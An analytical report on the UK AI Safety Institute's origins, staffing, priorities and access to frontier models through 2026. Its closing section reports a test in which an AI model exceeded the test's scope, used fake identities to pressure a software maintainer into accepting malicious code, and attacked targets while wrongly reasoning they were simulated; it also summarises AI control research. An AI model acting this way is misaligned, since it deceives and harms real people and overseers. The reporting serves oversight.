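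But companies do not all oppose the same rules. A large lab might welcome a licensing system that a small competitor could not afford. It would be more convincing if Open Philanthropy's grantees had supported a measure that every major lab opposed. Open Philanthropy also had its own ties to the labs, through its grant to OpenAI and its main donor's investment in Anthropic.

The reply also does not address the worry that one donor, Open Philanthropy, had shaped the field from which the government drew its experts. The size of its grants is a reason to ask about this, but an answer would require evidence that Open Philanthropy set conditions on what its grantees told officials, that an adviser changed a recommendation to protect a grant, or that Open Philanthropy helped choose people for government posts. The dossier's list of grants contains no such evidence.

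By 2025 critics in the United States were accusing Open Philanthropy of paying for exaggerated fears about AI, which they worried would hold the industry back. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Open Philanthropy supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and also saw enormous potential benefits in the technology. In Britain, The Citizens had instead worried that fear of AI would help the largest companies.

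### Financial interests in AI companies

The evidence about ideology and the evidence about shareholdings mostly concern different people. The documented conflicts of interest mainly involved the two venture capitalists, Hogarth and Clifford, neither of whom had made his career in effective altruism. Christiano and Krueger had much stronger ties to the movement, but they are not known to have held shares in an AI company while they worked with the taskforce.

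Christiano could still be an exception, because he might have kept a financial interest in OpenAI and the government has not published his declaration. Establishing a conflict would require knowing what he owned, whether he advised on a matter that could affect its value, and whether he stood aside. DSIT could have stated what he owned in reply to Byline Times.

The Lords committee looked at Hogarth's case more closely than the journalists could. Its members questioned him in public and Munby in private. The House of Lords report states that "there is no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. This is reassuring, but part of the evidence came from a private conversation, and the statement could mean either that the committee looked for a link and found none or that nobody had alleged one.

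The committee still thought DSIT had disclosed too little. It recommended that, for anyone in a prominent AI role, a public statement should confirm within six months that the agreed measures were complete. For Hogarth, that would have meant December 2023, and DSIT published his register ten months later.

Clifford's interests attracted more attention in 2026, when he took a job at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest". The case is stronger than any in the 2023 dossier because he was to work for an AI company while leading a public body that funds AI research, but it does not show that he favoured Anthropic three years earlier.

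### Who was left out

The critics' strongest complaint was that the government had shut out other kinds of expertise. It disbanded the AI Council on 7 July 2023 and closed the CDEI's advisory board on 9 September. Both groups had a broad view of AI, whereas the taskforce's new advisers, announced on 7 September, came mainly from security and technology. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that the CDEI board had eight members. The government had once expected them to help hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms.

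Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, defended this in November 2023. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that the members' terms had ended and that quarterly meetings were too slow for a fast-moving subject. The government would instead consult a pool of experts, including former AI Council members, when it needed them. The complaint about quarterly meetings is reasonable, but the taskforce also had an advisory board, and nobody has explained why a broader group could not have worked as quickly. Officials choose whom to consult from an informal pool, and the experts they leave out have no meeting at which to object.

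The Bishop of Leeds asked Camrose whether the institute employed any ethicists, and Camrose did not know. Sam Cannicott, a DSIT official, said that Rumman Chowdhury, a former CDEI board member, was now closely involved, but she did not take up her planned role. Chris Summerfield's appointment partly filled the gap, though he did not represent people harmed by AI.

Camrose also said that ministers had held 100 meetings with outside groups before the summit. He said large companies dominated the businesses invited to Bletchley because they were closest to building frontier models. Their dominance followed from the decision to hold a summit about frontier models, and the open letter's signatories disputed that decision. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill acknowledged the criticism of the narrow guest list but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead on AI at all.

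A list of the groups that asked the government for a meeting, and of those it turned down, would show how far the exclusion went. It would be harder to show that a wider group would have changed the institute's work. A union official could not have judged whether a model helped someone grow a pathogen, but could have made government officials explain why the institute was not testing software that rejects job applicants.

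Effective altruism is not needed to explain any of this. National security officials were the largest group on the advisory board, and Hogarth told the Lords that there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge". A government that saw AI mainly as a security problem might have invited mostly the same people even if the movement had never existed.

### Alarmists and servants of industry

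The critics accused many of the same people of both exaggerating AI's dangers and helping the companies that build it. Both accusations can be true if the alarm helps the companies in some way, although a company would not usually want the public to think its product might kill everyone.

A *Nature* editorial from June 2023, an extract of which appears in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of doomsday encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It said such talk also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists decide who counts as an expert. Marsh, in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, allows that some of these people may be acting in good faith, since technologists naturally find the latest systems more interesting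 than older, duller ones that are already causing harm.

The alarm could also lead to rules that protect large companies. Suppose a licence to train powerful models costs £5 million a year in tests and paperwork. A lab with £1 billion in revenue would spend 0.5 per cent of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with £10 million would spend half of its revenue. Someone who campaigned for the licence out of fear of bioweapons would have helped the lab compete with the start-up, perhaps without wanting to.

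The two accusations conflict when someone alarmed about AI supports measures that would hurt the labs. A pause in training larger models would delay the labs' next products, and strict liability for accidents could cost them a lot of money. People who press for such measures may be wrong about the danger, but they are not serving the companies on those issues. The critics therefore needed to look at what each adviser recommended, which neither Byline Times nor The Citizens did.

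According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found experimentally that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's current harms. This counts against the simplest form of the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts people from those harms. It is less informative about a government department, where a minister has limited time and a researcher assigned to biological weapons cannot spend the same day on biased hiring software.

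Sunak's policy suited both the labs and the safety community in some respects. He paid for a team to study catastrophic risk and declined to rush into regulation, asking how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. Safety researchers gained a place to do their work inside government, and the companies avoided binding rules for the time being. This result is consistent with a secret alliance between them, but one would also expect it from a Conservative government that had promised light regulation in March and become frightened by the summer.

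## How far recruits' backgrounds set the institute's priorities

In March 2023 the British government treated catastrophic AI risk as one of many concerns. By November it had a long-term institute whose main job was to test for that risk, and many of the people it had hired in between had worried about it for years. Rishi Sunak had made safety a priority before most of them arrived, so they probably did not change the government's mind. Their influence is easier to see in the institute's later work, especially its research on loss of control.

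### From public services to frontier risk

In the white paper's box on coordinating risk assessment, the UK government gave existential risk and AI-related threats to biosecurity as examples of "high impact but low probability" risks. It also warned there that a policy friendly to innovation meant tolerating some risk.

The taskforce's first brief, in April, was to build British capability in foundation models, use them in public services, and make them safe. By 18 June, when the UK government announced Hogarth's appointment, safety research had become "a key focus" for the months before the summit. The taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, but in a statement to Parliament on 19 September, Donelan still said it would strengthen British AI capability and deliver uses for the public sector. It kept those two jobs until 2 November, when the safety researchers became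 the institute and the other work stayed with the department.

At Bletchley the taskforce gave ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The institute's list of subjects was similar, but its contents changed over the next fifteen months.

| Area | Founding document, November 2023 | Progress report, February 2024 | Kyle's letter, February 2025 |
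|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, disinformation | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse |
| Effects on society | Bias, discrimination, privacy, democracy, psychological effects | How using AI affects people, and what they use it for | Bias and freedom of speech ruled out |
| Loss of control | Deception, self-replication, resisting human intervention | Deception, self-replication, building more powerful models | Kept |
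| Safeguards | Limits of existing protections | Strength against attack | Not discussed |

By February 2024, a year before a Labour minister ruled out work on bias, the institute's description of its testing no longer mentioned bias or discrimination. This doesn't prove that the work had stopped, because a short progress report can leave out work that is still going on. But it makes it harder to attribute the whole change to the institute's new name.

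### Which came first

Recruits cannot have caused a decision that ministers took before hearing from them, so the order of events rules out some explanations. However, the date of an announcement is only a rough guide to when someone began giving advice.

| Date | Decision or event | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | White paper | |
| April 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce | Rajkumar joins DSIT, by Hogarth's account; Clifford advises on the taskforce's development |
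| 24 May 2023 | Sunak discusses existential threats with the heads of three labs | |
| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces the summit | |
| 12 June 2023 | Sunak announces the labs' promise of access | Hogarth's term begins |
| 7 September 2023 | The taskforce takes its new name | Government announces seven advisers, Gal and Krueger |
| 30 October 2023 | Taskforce lists its summit demonstrations | Government announces Leung and Chowdhury |
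| 2 November 2023 | The institute replaces the taskforce | |
| 5 February 2024 | Institute lists four areas of testing | Government announces Irving and Summerfield; Chowdhury will not take up her role |

Most of the recruits joined too late to have caused the first shift towards safety. These included Christiano and Krueger, who had the clearest ties to effective altruism.

Two people were involved early enough that they could have shaped the institute's priorities. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers named Matt Clifford as their adviser on developing the taskforce until they found a chair, so he was helping to design it a month before Sunak met the lab chiefs. Nitarshan Rajkumar was also in government early, perhaps for longer than Hogarth suggested. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that he had advised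 the technology department and its predecessor for two years by August 2024, which would put him in government before the white paper. Hogarth said Rajkumar had "materially influenced" Britain's investments in frontier AI safety.

Hogarth is a borderline case. Ministers must have talked to him before his term began, and his essay on "God-like AI" had been in print since April. He had more opportunity to influence the second change, when the taskforce lost its other two jobs, because that came in November. Six days after his term started, he was telling potential recruits that the whole £100 million was for safety.

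The advice that Clifford, Rajkumar and Hogarth gave ministers between April and June 2023 would be better evidence on this question than any list of their connections, but it isn't public.

### Sunak, the security services and an empty niche

Sunak seems to have needed little persuading. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, cited by TIME, the lab chiefs had been talking politely about economic opportunities on 24 May when he surprised them by asking about risks and why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety did not publish that declaration until 30 May, so Sunak may have seen it early, or the sources may have merged two conversations. But the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), published on the day of the meeting, confirms that they discussed "existential threats".

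The lab chiefs might have suggested the idea themselves in earlier contacts, though Anthropic, at least, seems to have had few opportunities. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records only this one meeting with the company while Sunak was in office, apart from large events where he may have encountered it.

Public warnings from scientists had been building since the pause letter in March. After the 30 May declaration, Sunak said he was looking at the issue "very carefully". Members of the safety community organised both the letter and the declaration, so the movement could still have had influence under this explanation. But that influence would have come from outside government, through a campaign whose statements anyone could read and dispute, rather than through the appointment of a few advisers.

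Officials elsewhere in Whitehall had also started studying the risks of frontier AI. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, was a separate office with its own staff. It began research for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) in April, two months before Hogarth arrived, and drew on more than 50 experts.

National security is another reason for the institute's choice of risks. The three security officials on the advisory board joined in September, but people in such posts can reach a prime minister without one. The risks they work on also suited a government laboratory. In the institute's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because they needed very sensitive knowledge. A university can't easily compare a chatbot's answers with classified information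 about weapons, though it can check whether the chatbot gives worse careers advice to women.

Being first was also an attraction. Ministers advertised the "world's first AI Safety Institute" in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and Hogarth had recruited people to what he called the first team of its kind in a G7 government. The European Union was already negotiating a law that dealt with discriminatory uses of AI, so Britain would not have stood out by studying those. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* later observed that the summit was a political risk for Sunak and that concrete results were not guaranteed. A testing institute gave him something to announce at the end of it.

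These explanations are hard to separate because they often predict the same thing. Effective altruists and intelligence agencies both worry about biological weapons, so an institute that tests for them could have got the idea from either. Sunak also told The New York Times in 2026 that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Hogarth had used nearly the same words in September 2023, and there is no way to tell who got them from whom.

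Loss of control is a better test of the community's influence, since few people outside the safety community and the labs were studying it in 2023. The community's contribution shows in the wording. In his first report for the Frontier AI Taskforce, Hogarth described ARC Evals as testing models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning whether a model could copy itself and cope with obstacles without human help. Two months later, the institute's founding document listed the ability to "autonomously replicate, or adapt to human attempts to intervene" among the things the institute would look for. Someone in government could have picked up the phrase by reading, but it more likely came through the taskforce's partnership with ARC Evals.

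The government also asked people outside the AI safety community for comments. *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a UK government discussion paper for the summit, had eight reviewers. They included Bengio and Christiano from the advisory board, as well as Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about predictions of AI catastrophe, and John McDermid, who studies the safety of engineered systems. The reviewers did not decide what the paper said, and reviewing a paper gives someone much less influence than choosing a team's work for a year. Still, officials had received objections from at least one prominent sceptic before the summit.

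Sunak's own interest was probably the main reason the taskforce moved towards safety, but the security agencies' concerns and the chance for the UK to lead also helped. Clifford and Rajkumar may have shaped that interest. The later recruits could instead decide what "safety" would mean in a laboratory.

### Rumman Chowdhury's short appointment

Critics of the institute could most reasonably cite the case of Rumman Chowdhury, whom the Frontier AI Taskforce announced on 30 October 2023 as an expert in evaluating social harms. She ran Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI systems. That summer she had helped lead the largest public exercise in red-teaming generative AI, at the hacker conference DEF CON. Before that she had led Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability. Unlike most of the senior recruits, she had worked mainly on harms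 that existing systems were already causing.

She was to develop the taskforce's work on AI's effects on society and on "safety infrastructure". The announcement came on the same day as the open letter to Sunak, three days before the institute launched. An official told a Lords committee in November that she was closely involved.

Chowdhury had left by 5 February 2024, fourteen weeks after the announcement. Hogarth reported that day that the two had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating", in part so that she could keep working on her other projects. He described her as someone "we announced as a Research Director in October", but the October report had not given her that title, so the terms of the job may have been unsettled from the start.

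"In part" implies there was another reason, which neither Chowdhury nor the government appears to have stated publicly, but several are plausible. She was running an organisation, which is harder to combine with a government job than a professorship is, and the institute might one day have wanted to buy that organisation's services. Civil service pay or paperwork could have put her off. She could also have disagreed with her colleagues about how much her subject mattered, or found that they had already decided. Only this last possibility would support the claim that the safety community pushed out other concerns, and the only evidence for it is the timing.

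The institute kept the job. On the day Hogarth reported her departure, he announced that Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the work on societal impacts. Summerfield was one of the institute's three research directors, so it is unlikely that the institute wanted to drop the subject.

Chowdhury had spent years looking for unfairness in deployed systems, whereas Summerfield studied how people learn and make decisions. The institute's best-known research on society since then has been about persuasion. It ran experiments with nearly 77,000 participants on what makes conversational AI change people's political opinions, and published the results in *Science* with Summerfield as a co-author. In 2026 the AI Security Institute was posting work of this kind under the heading "Human Influence", including a five-language benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose that they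 are AI when asked.

This is some of the better evidence that a recruit's background affected the institute's priorities, and it doesn't involve effective altruism. If Chowdhury had been in charge, the same budget might well have funded tests of whether models treat Black and white job applicants differently. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Hogarth described the area in its narrower form on the day he announced Summerfield, so officials may have settled on the scope first and then looked for someone to fit it.

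### How much effort went into societal harms

Societal harms had an equal share on paper, as one of four demonstrations at the summit and one of four areas of testing, but these categories are weak evidence of how much effort went into each. The institute has not published the size of its teams, so the best available evidence is what it advertised, bought and published.

If the institute had divided its 23 researchers equally among its subjects in February 2024, about six would have worked on societal impacts. The vacancies Hogarth highlighted that month included team leaders for cyber and safeguards, but none for societal impacts. He may not have listed every vacancy, and Summerfield had only just arrived.

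Contracts show the same imbalance. The known contracts with Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, Pattern Labs and Rethink Priorities, plus one for laboratory studies in biology, had initial or final values totalling about £6.2 million. The published descriptions mention biology, cyberattacks, jailbreaks and autonomous AI. None mentions discrimination or privacy, although the description of the first Faculty contract, for research before the summit, is too vague to classify. Contracts probably exaggerate the imbalance, because the institute could run an experiment on persuasion without a specialist supplier, using little more than an online panel of volunteers and a few social scientists.

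The institute also made a small but real commitment to social research. In October 2024 it invited researchers in universities, companies and civil society to apply for grants of up to £200,000 for "systemic AI safety", which covers the institutions and infrastructure that AI affects as well as the models.

In the autumn of 2026, the AI Security Institute featured three pieces of work on its home page: the persuasion study, a partnership with Google DeepMind, and a comparison of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. The comparison found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A home page is publicity, but this one shows that the institute still promoted its social science despite having "Security" in its name.

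The institute kept studying societal impacts but probably gave them less than a quarter of its effort. In that work, it prioritised the effects of conversations with AI over the harms that unions and civil liberties groups had complained about, such as an algorithm firing someone. Those harms often come from software too simple to count as frontier AI, so an institute confined to the most advanced models would have missed many of them whoever led the work.

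### The new name and what Labour removed

Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, seven months after taking office. The new name did not itself change the research, but Kyle (2025) also told the Commons science committee that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would handle those through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The previous government had launched that challenge in 2023 with £400,000 on offer, compared with £100 million for the taskforce.

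Kyle also added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on research into crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and described its collaboration with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. In the parallel statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), ministers linked this work to their plan for economic growth, arguing that Britain could not benefit from AI without controlling its risks.

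None of these changes looks like the work of the safety community. Fraud has never been among effective altruism's main causes, and the community had no particular reason to want bias excluded by name. American politics is a more likely influence. Three days before the announcement, Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and complained about ideological bias and censorship in AI. The institute was not known for research on freedom of speech, so the promise not to focus on it was probably meant to reassure the Trump administration. Kyle said the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

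AI Now (2025) criticised the change for a different reason. It saw the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards military and intelligence uses of frontier AI, and argued that these systems bring their own security risks because they are vulnerable to cyberattack. This is a fair warning about government policy, but the partnership Kyle described was for assessing what models can do, and testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from deploying it in a weapon.

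Kyle kept loss of control on the institute's agenda. Near the end of his letter, he cited Bengio's international report, warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that the government must not ignore these risks. A minister who was cutting subjects to please Washington or to look tough could easily have cut this one. The institute's own experts may have persuaded him to keep it, since by then they were the ones briefing ministers on the subject.

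### Changes at the top

If a few founders had imposed their priorities on an unwilling government, those priorities should have weakened as the founders and their political backers left. Sunak lost the election in July 2024, and Rajkumar left the next month. Krueger had left by February. Ollie Ilott, the first director, moved to a more senior job in the department in 2025.

Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced Ilott. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported the appointment a month after he had started, and the institute confirmed it only when Transformer asked. Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. His UK government biography, *Adam Beaumont*, mentions running an AI research laboratory and managing crises during major terrorist incidents. Transformer wrote that the appointment appeared to "cement" the institute's focus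 on national security.

Beaumont's appointment probably brought the institute closer to the intelligence agencies, but its other research, including work on human influence and on AI systems escaping control, continued to appear. Either he agreed with the existing priorities, or he had little chance to change them as a temporary director with less than a year in the job.

Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026, when the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to him to complain that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. By the end of November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

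De Zoete had already advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street. Burnikell was head of safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce, before it changed its name, and later set the institute's research strategy, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. He is a career official who had worked on the pandemic, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees. People like him had at least as much formal say over what the institute studied as the recruits from labs and nonprofits, but accounts that concentrate on those recruits leave them out.

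The priorities survived under three prime ministers, but this is weaker evidence against the recruits' influence than it first seems. Leung, whom the Cabinet Office credited with helping to build the institute's research programme, was chief technology officer until the end of September 2026 and then became vice-chair. Specialists hired to work on a risk also have good reason to tell each new minister that it matters, and they may be right.

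Events gave ministers their own reasons to agree. In September 2026 Andy Burnham, by then Prime Minister, faced questions in the Commons after an Anthropic researcher said there was a more than 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". Like Kyle, he answered a question about catastrophe by talking about security. Politicians with no connection to the 2023 recruits seem comfortable with the institute's work when they can describe it in terms of security.

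### Geoffrey Irving and alignment research

The institute's research on alignment and control owes more to one person, Irving, than any other part of its programme does. In autumn 2024 he wrote that, when he started that April, most of the technical work was testing models for dangerous abilities and testing their safeguards. He was spending most of his own time on safety cases for loss of control. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways, but nobody knew how to write a convincing one for an AI model that might be trying to deceive its testers.

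There was already room for such work. The founding document promised "foundational AI safety research", and Hogarth had said in February that the institute would look beyond evaluations. But alignment was not among the document's examples of new approaches to safer AI, which included studying the effects of training models on AI-generated data, reducing the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants and making open-source development more responsible. Ministers had approved foundational safety research as a broad category, and Irving devoted much of it to alignment, the subject he knew best.

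In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he prepared to leave for family reasons, Irving recalls that he saw his move from DeepMind as giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed then that most of the research he cared about belonged inside companies, where staff had better access to the models. He now calls that "a bad take" and blames it partly on groupthink among the labs' safety teams. His account counts against the view that he joined the government to carry out a movement's research agenda.

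Irving and his colleagues set up a safety case team soon after he arrived and later split it into several teams. One took up AI control, an approach developed by Redwood Research that aims to stop a model from doing damage even if it is working against its operators. No company had such defences then, so the researchers simulated them. One side designed protections, and the other played a hostile model trying to get past them. Irving reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this sort.

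The AI Security Institute's other main line of work was alignment itself, for which it funded outside researchers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with about £15 million. The institute reported its total grant funding in 2026 as more than £15 million, so alignment must account for a large part of it. Fifteen million pounds would have paid for 75 of the largest systemic safety grants.

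This money went to a field whose members mostly belong to the safety community, and a scientist from that field had helped make the case for it. That would be unremarkable in most areas of science. A government that hires a leading malaria researcher expects to fund malaria research, and some of the grants will go to the researcher's former colleagues. The objection is stronger here because experts disagree about whether loss of control is a realistic danger. Irving acknowledges "wide disagreement" about the threat and describes AI risks as ranging from those already present to those that may never appear.

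His direct share of the work shrank as the institute grew. At first he spent about 80 per cent of his technical advising time on safety cases and the rest on broader questions. By the end he spent about 20 per cent on alignment and 80 per cent across most of the research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk. Others had taken over the narrower work, which should make it easier for the alignment team to continue without him. Because he had firm views about catastrophic risk, the broader role also gave those views influence over nearly everything else the institute studied.

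Irving planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research in California and to keep advising the institute. His successor could still redirect the research, for example by spending the next £15 million on defending hospitals and power stations against AI-assisted attacks. That would be easier to justify to a minister who sees AI as a security problem, and most of the people who first argued for alignment research would no longer be on the staff to defend it.

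## The institute's dealings with the companies its staff came from

In August 2026 the institute reported that an Anthropic model had tried to deceive a real person during one of its tests. Four weeks later Anthropic released its most powerful model without letting the institute test it first. In October the White House dropped its objection to such tests, and within a fortnight the institute published a second, more detailed report on the earlier model's behaviour. A captured institute would probably have kept quiet then. But the weeks without access showed how easily a company or a foreign government could shut the institute out, regardless of who worked there.

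### Telling capture from weakness

If former lab employees had captured the institute, its findings about the labs would tend to be mild, late or anonymised, and it would treat its staff's old employers better than their rivals. An independent institute would name the models it tested, publish results that embarrassed companies and identify any company that refused to cooperate.

This test is flawed because the institute cannot require companies to hand over their models. Staff with no ties to any lab might also leave out a company's name if the company made that a condition of access. Whether the institute treated some labs differently from others therefore matters more than whether a finding was anonymous.

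| Conduct | If staff favour their former employers | If independent staff depend on goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| Naming models | Former employers stay anonymous more often | Any company can ask for anonymity |
| Damaging findings | Mildest for former employers | Mild for any company whose next model the institute needs |
| Refusals of access | Silence about former employers | Silence about every company |

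Among the senior recruits of 2023 and 2024, Leung and Irving had ties to OpenAI, and Irving and Summerfield had ties to Google DeepMind. None of them came from Anthropic.

### Promises of access, 2023 to 2026

Sunak announced in June 2023 that the three leading labs would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. The companies could satisfy that wording by providing either kind of access. Early access could mean weeks with an unreleased model, while priority access could mean better service on a model the public was already using.

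In February 2024 the institute announced that it had begun testing models before their developers released them. In April Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not allowed this. Both accounts could be true if one company had cooperated and the others had not. On 28 May the Commons science committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish its reasons for refusing. No such list appears to be public.

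By the time of the committee's report, Leung had been on the staff for seven months and Irving had just arrived. If personal connections were enough to obtain models, the institute should have obtained them easily.

Access improved later in 2024, and the institute later signed agreements with several companies. AISI lists an expanded research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, a partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs in February 2026, and one with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The Google DeepMind agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which normally records intentions without creating legal duties. Ministers were open about how much they relied on such arrangements. In a February 2025 statement, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), they described the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships"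 with companies.

### The White House intervenes

By the summer of 2026 the companies no longer had full control over who could use their models. In June the American government temporarily banned foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A peer said in the House of Lords that month that the White House had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off foreign users. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

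Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved organisations working in cybersecurity and the life sciences, two of the institute's main subjects. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release for the first time. The company explained that only American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, added that similar American testing bodies had received the model. That week the institute tested OpenAI's new model, Astra.

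The timing looked suspicious because the institute had criticised Mythos 5 only four weeks earlier, but *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) noted that Anthropic had not connected the two events. A better explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it the next day. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless the White House made an exception or OpenAI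 did not follow the policy.

The two companies had released three more models on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test them, but neither company replied to his request for confirmation. It is clear that Anthropic withheld at least one model, but less clear what OpenAI did.

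The White House then reversed the ban. Citing a *Telegraph* report of 11 October, Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) attributed the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of 17 days runs from the Politico report to the *Telegraph* report. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the ban lasted 40 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers could now share models with Britain without running afoul of the administration, but the reversal did not require them to do so.

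The senior recruits' backgrounds do not help explain this episode. The White House made the same request to OpenAI, which had former employees in the institute's leadership, and to Anthropic, which had none among the early senior recruits. An institute staffed entirely by career civil servants would have faced the same problem.

A British law requiring companies to submit models would have helped against a reluctant company, but much less against Washington, because Anthropic would have had to defy one of the two governments or keep the model out of Britain. When the Business and Trade Committee discussed delayed access in July (*Oral evidence*, 2026), Narayan said he wanted to give Britain more bargaining power by securing enough chips, buying them from more suppliers and building British technology in a few areas. This could take years, but the institute needs each new model within weeks.

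### From colours to company names

In May 2024 the institute published its first technical results, on five models that it identified only by colour. It had tested their knowledge of chemistry and biology, their hacking skills, their ability to act on their own and the strength of their safeguards. Simple tricks could get past the safeguards of all five. This reflected badly on the industry, but no particular company had to answer for it, and customers could not use it to choose a safer product. Since the institute withheld every name, the report is evidence that it was cautious towards companies in general, but not that it favoured any of them.

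The institute was naming models by the end of that year. With its American counterpart, it published assessments of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The two institutes tested both models before release, but published their reports about four weeks after Sonnet's release and two weeks after o1's. Until then, users had to decide whether to trust the models without seeing the test results, which the companies could already have acted on.

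These reports named OpenAI despite its connection with Leung and Irving. The institute's list of announcements has no equivalent post about a Google DeepMind model, but that is weak evidence that Irving's and Summerfield's connections with the company influenced what the institute published. The institute may have published its results elsewhere, or Google may have agreed to testing but not to publication.

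### An Anthropic model's misconduct

The best evidence about the institute's independence comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026. The institute was measuring the hacking abilities of seven models by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Staff had enabled internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking to see how much the models could do.

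Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that models acted outside the intended scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 per cent of its 43 runs, compared with about 1 per cent for the other six models combined. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

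The institute published an incident report on 4 August that named both companies' models. It also disclosed that the institute's own staff had set up some of the instructions wrongly and had no purpose-built system for watching the test as it ran. They discovered the problem only because general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic.

This openness is weaker evidence of independence than it might seem. People outside the institute had already seen some of the model's behaviour, so the institute could not have counted on keeping it secret. The institute also had to explain its own security failure, and emphasising the model's behaviour would have made that failure look less serious.

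The second report, on 23 October, is more convincing because the institute could have let the matter drop. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5. They recommended that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This recommendation makes it harder for any developer to dismiss a bad result by arguing that the model knew it was being tested.

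Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. The company accepted that the model's unsanctioned actions had affected real people and organisations, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also pointed out that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was the institute's standard practice at the time but no longer is.

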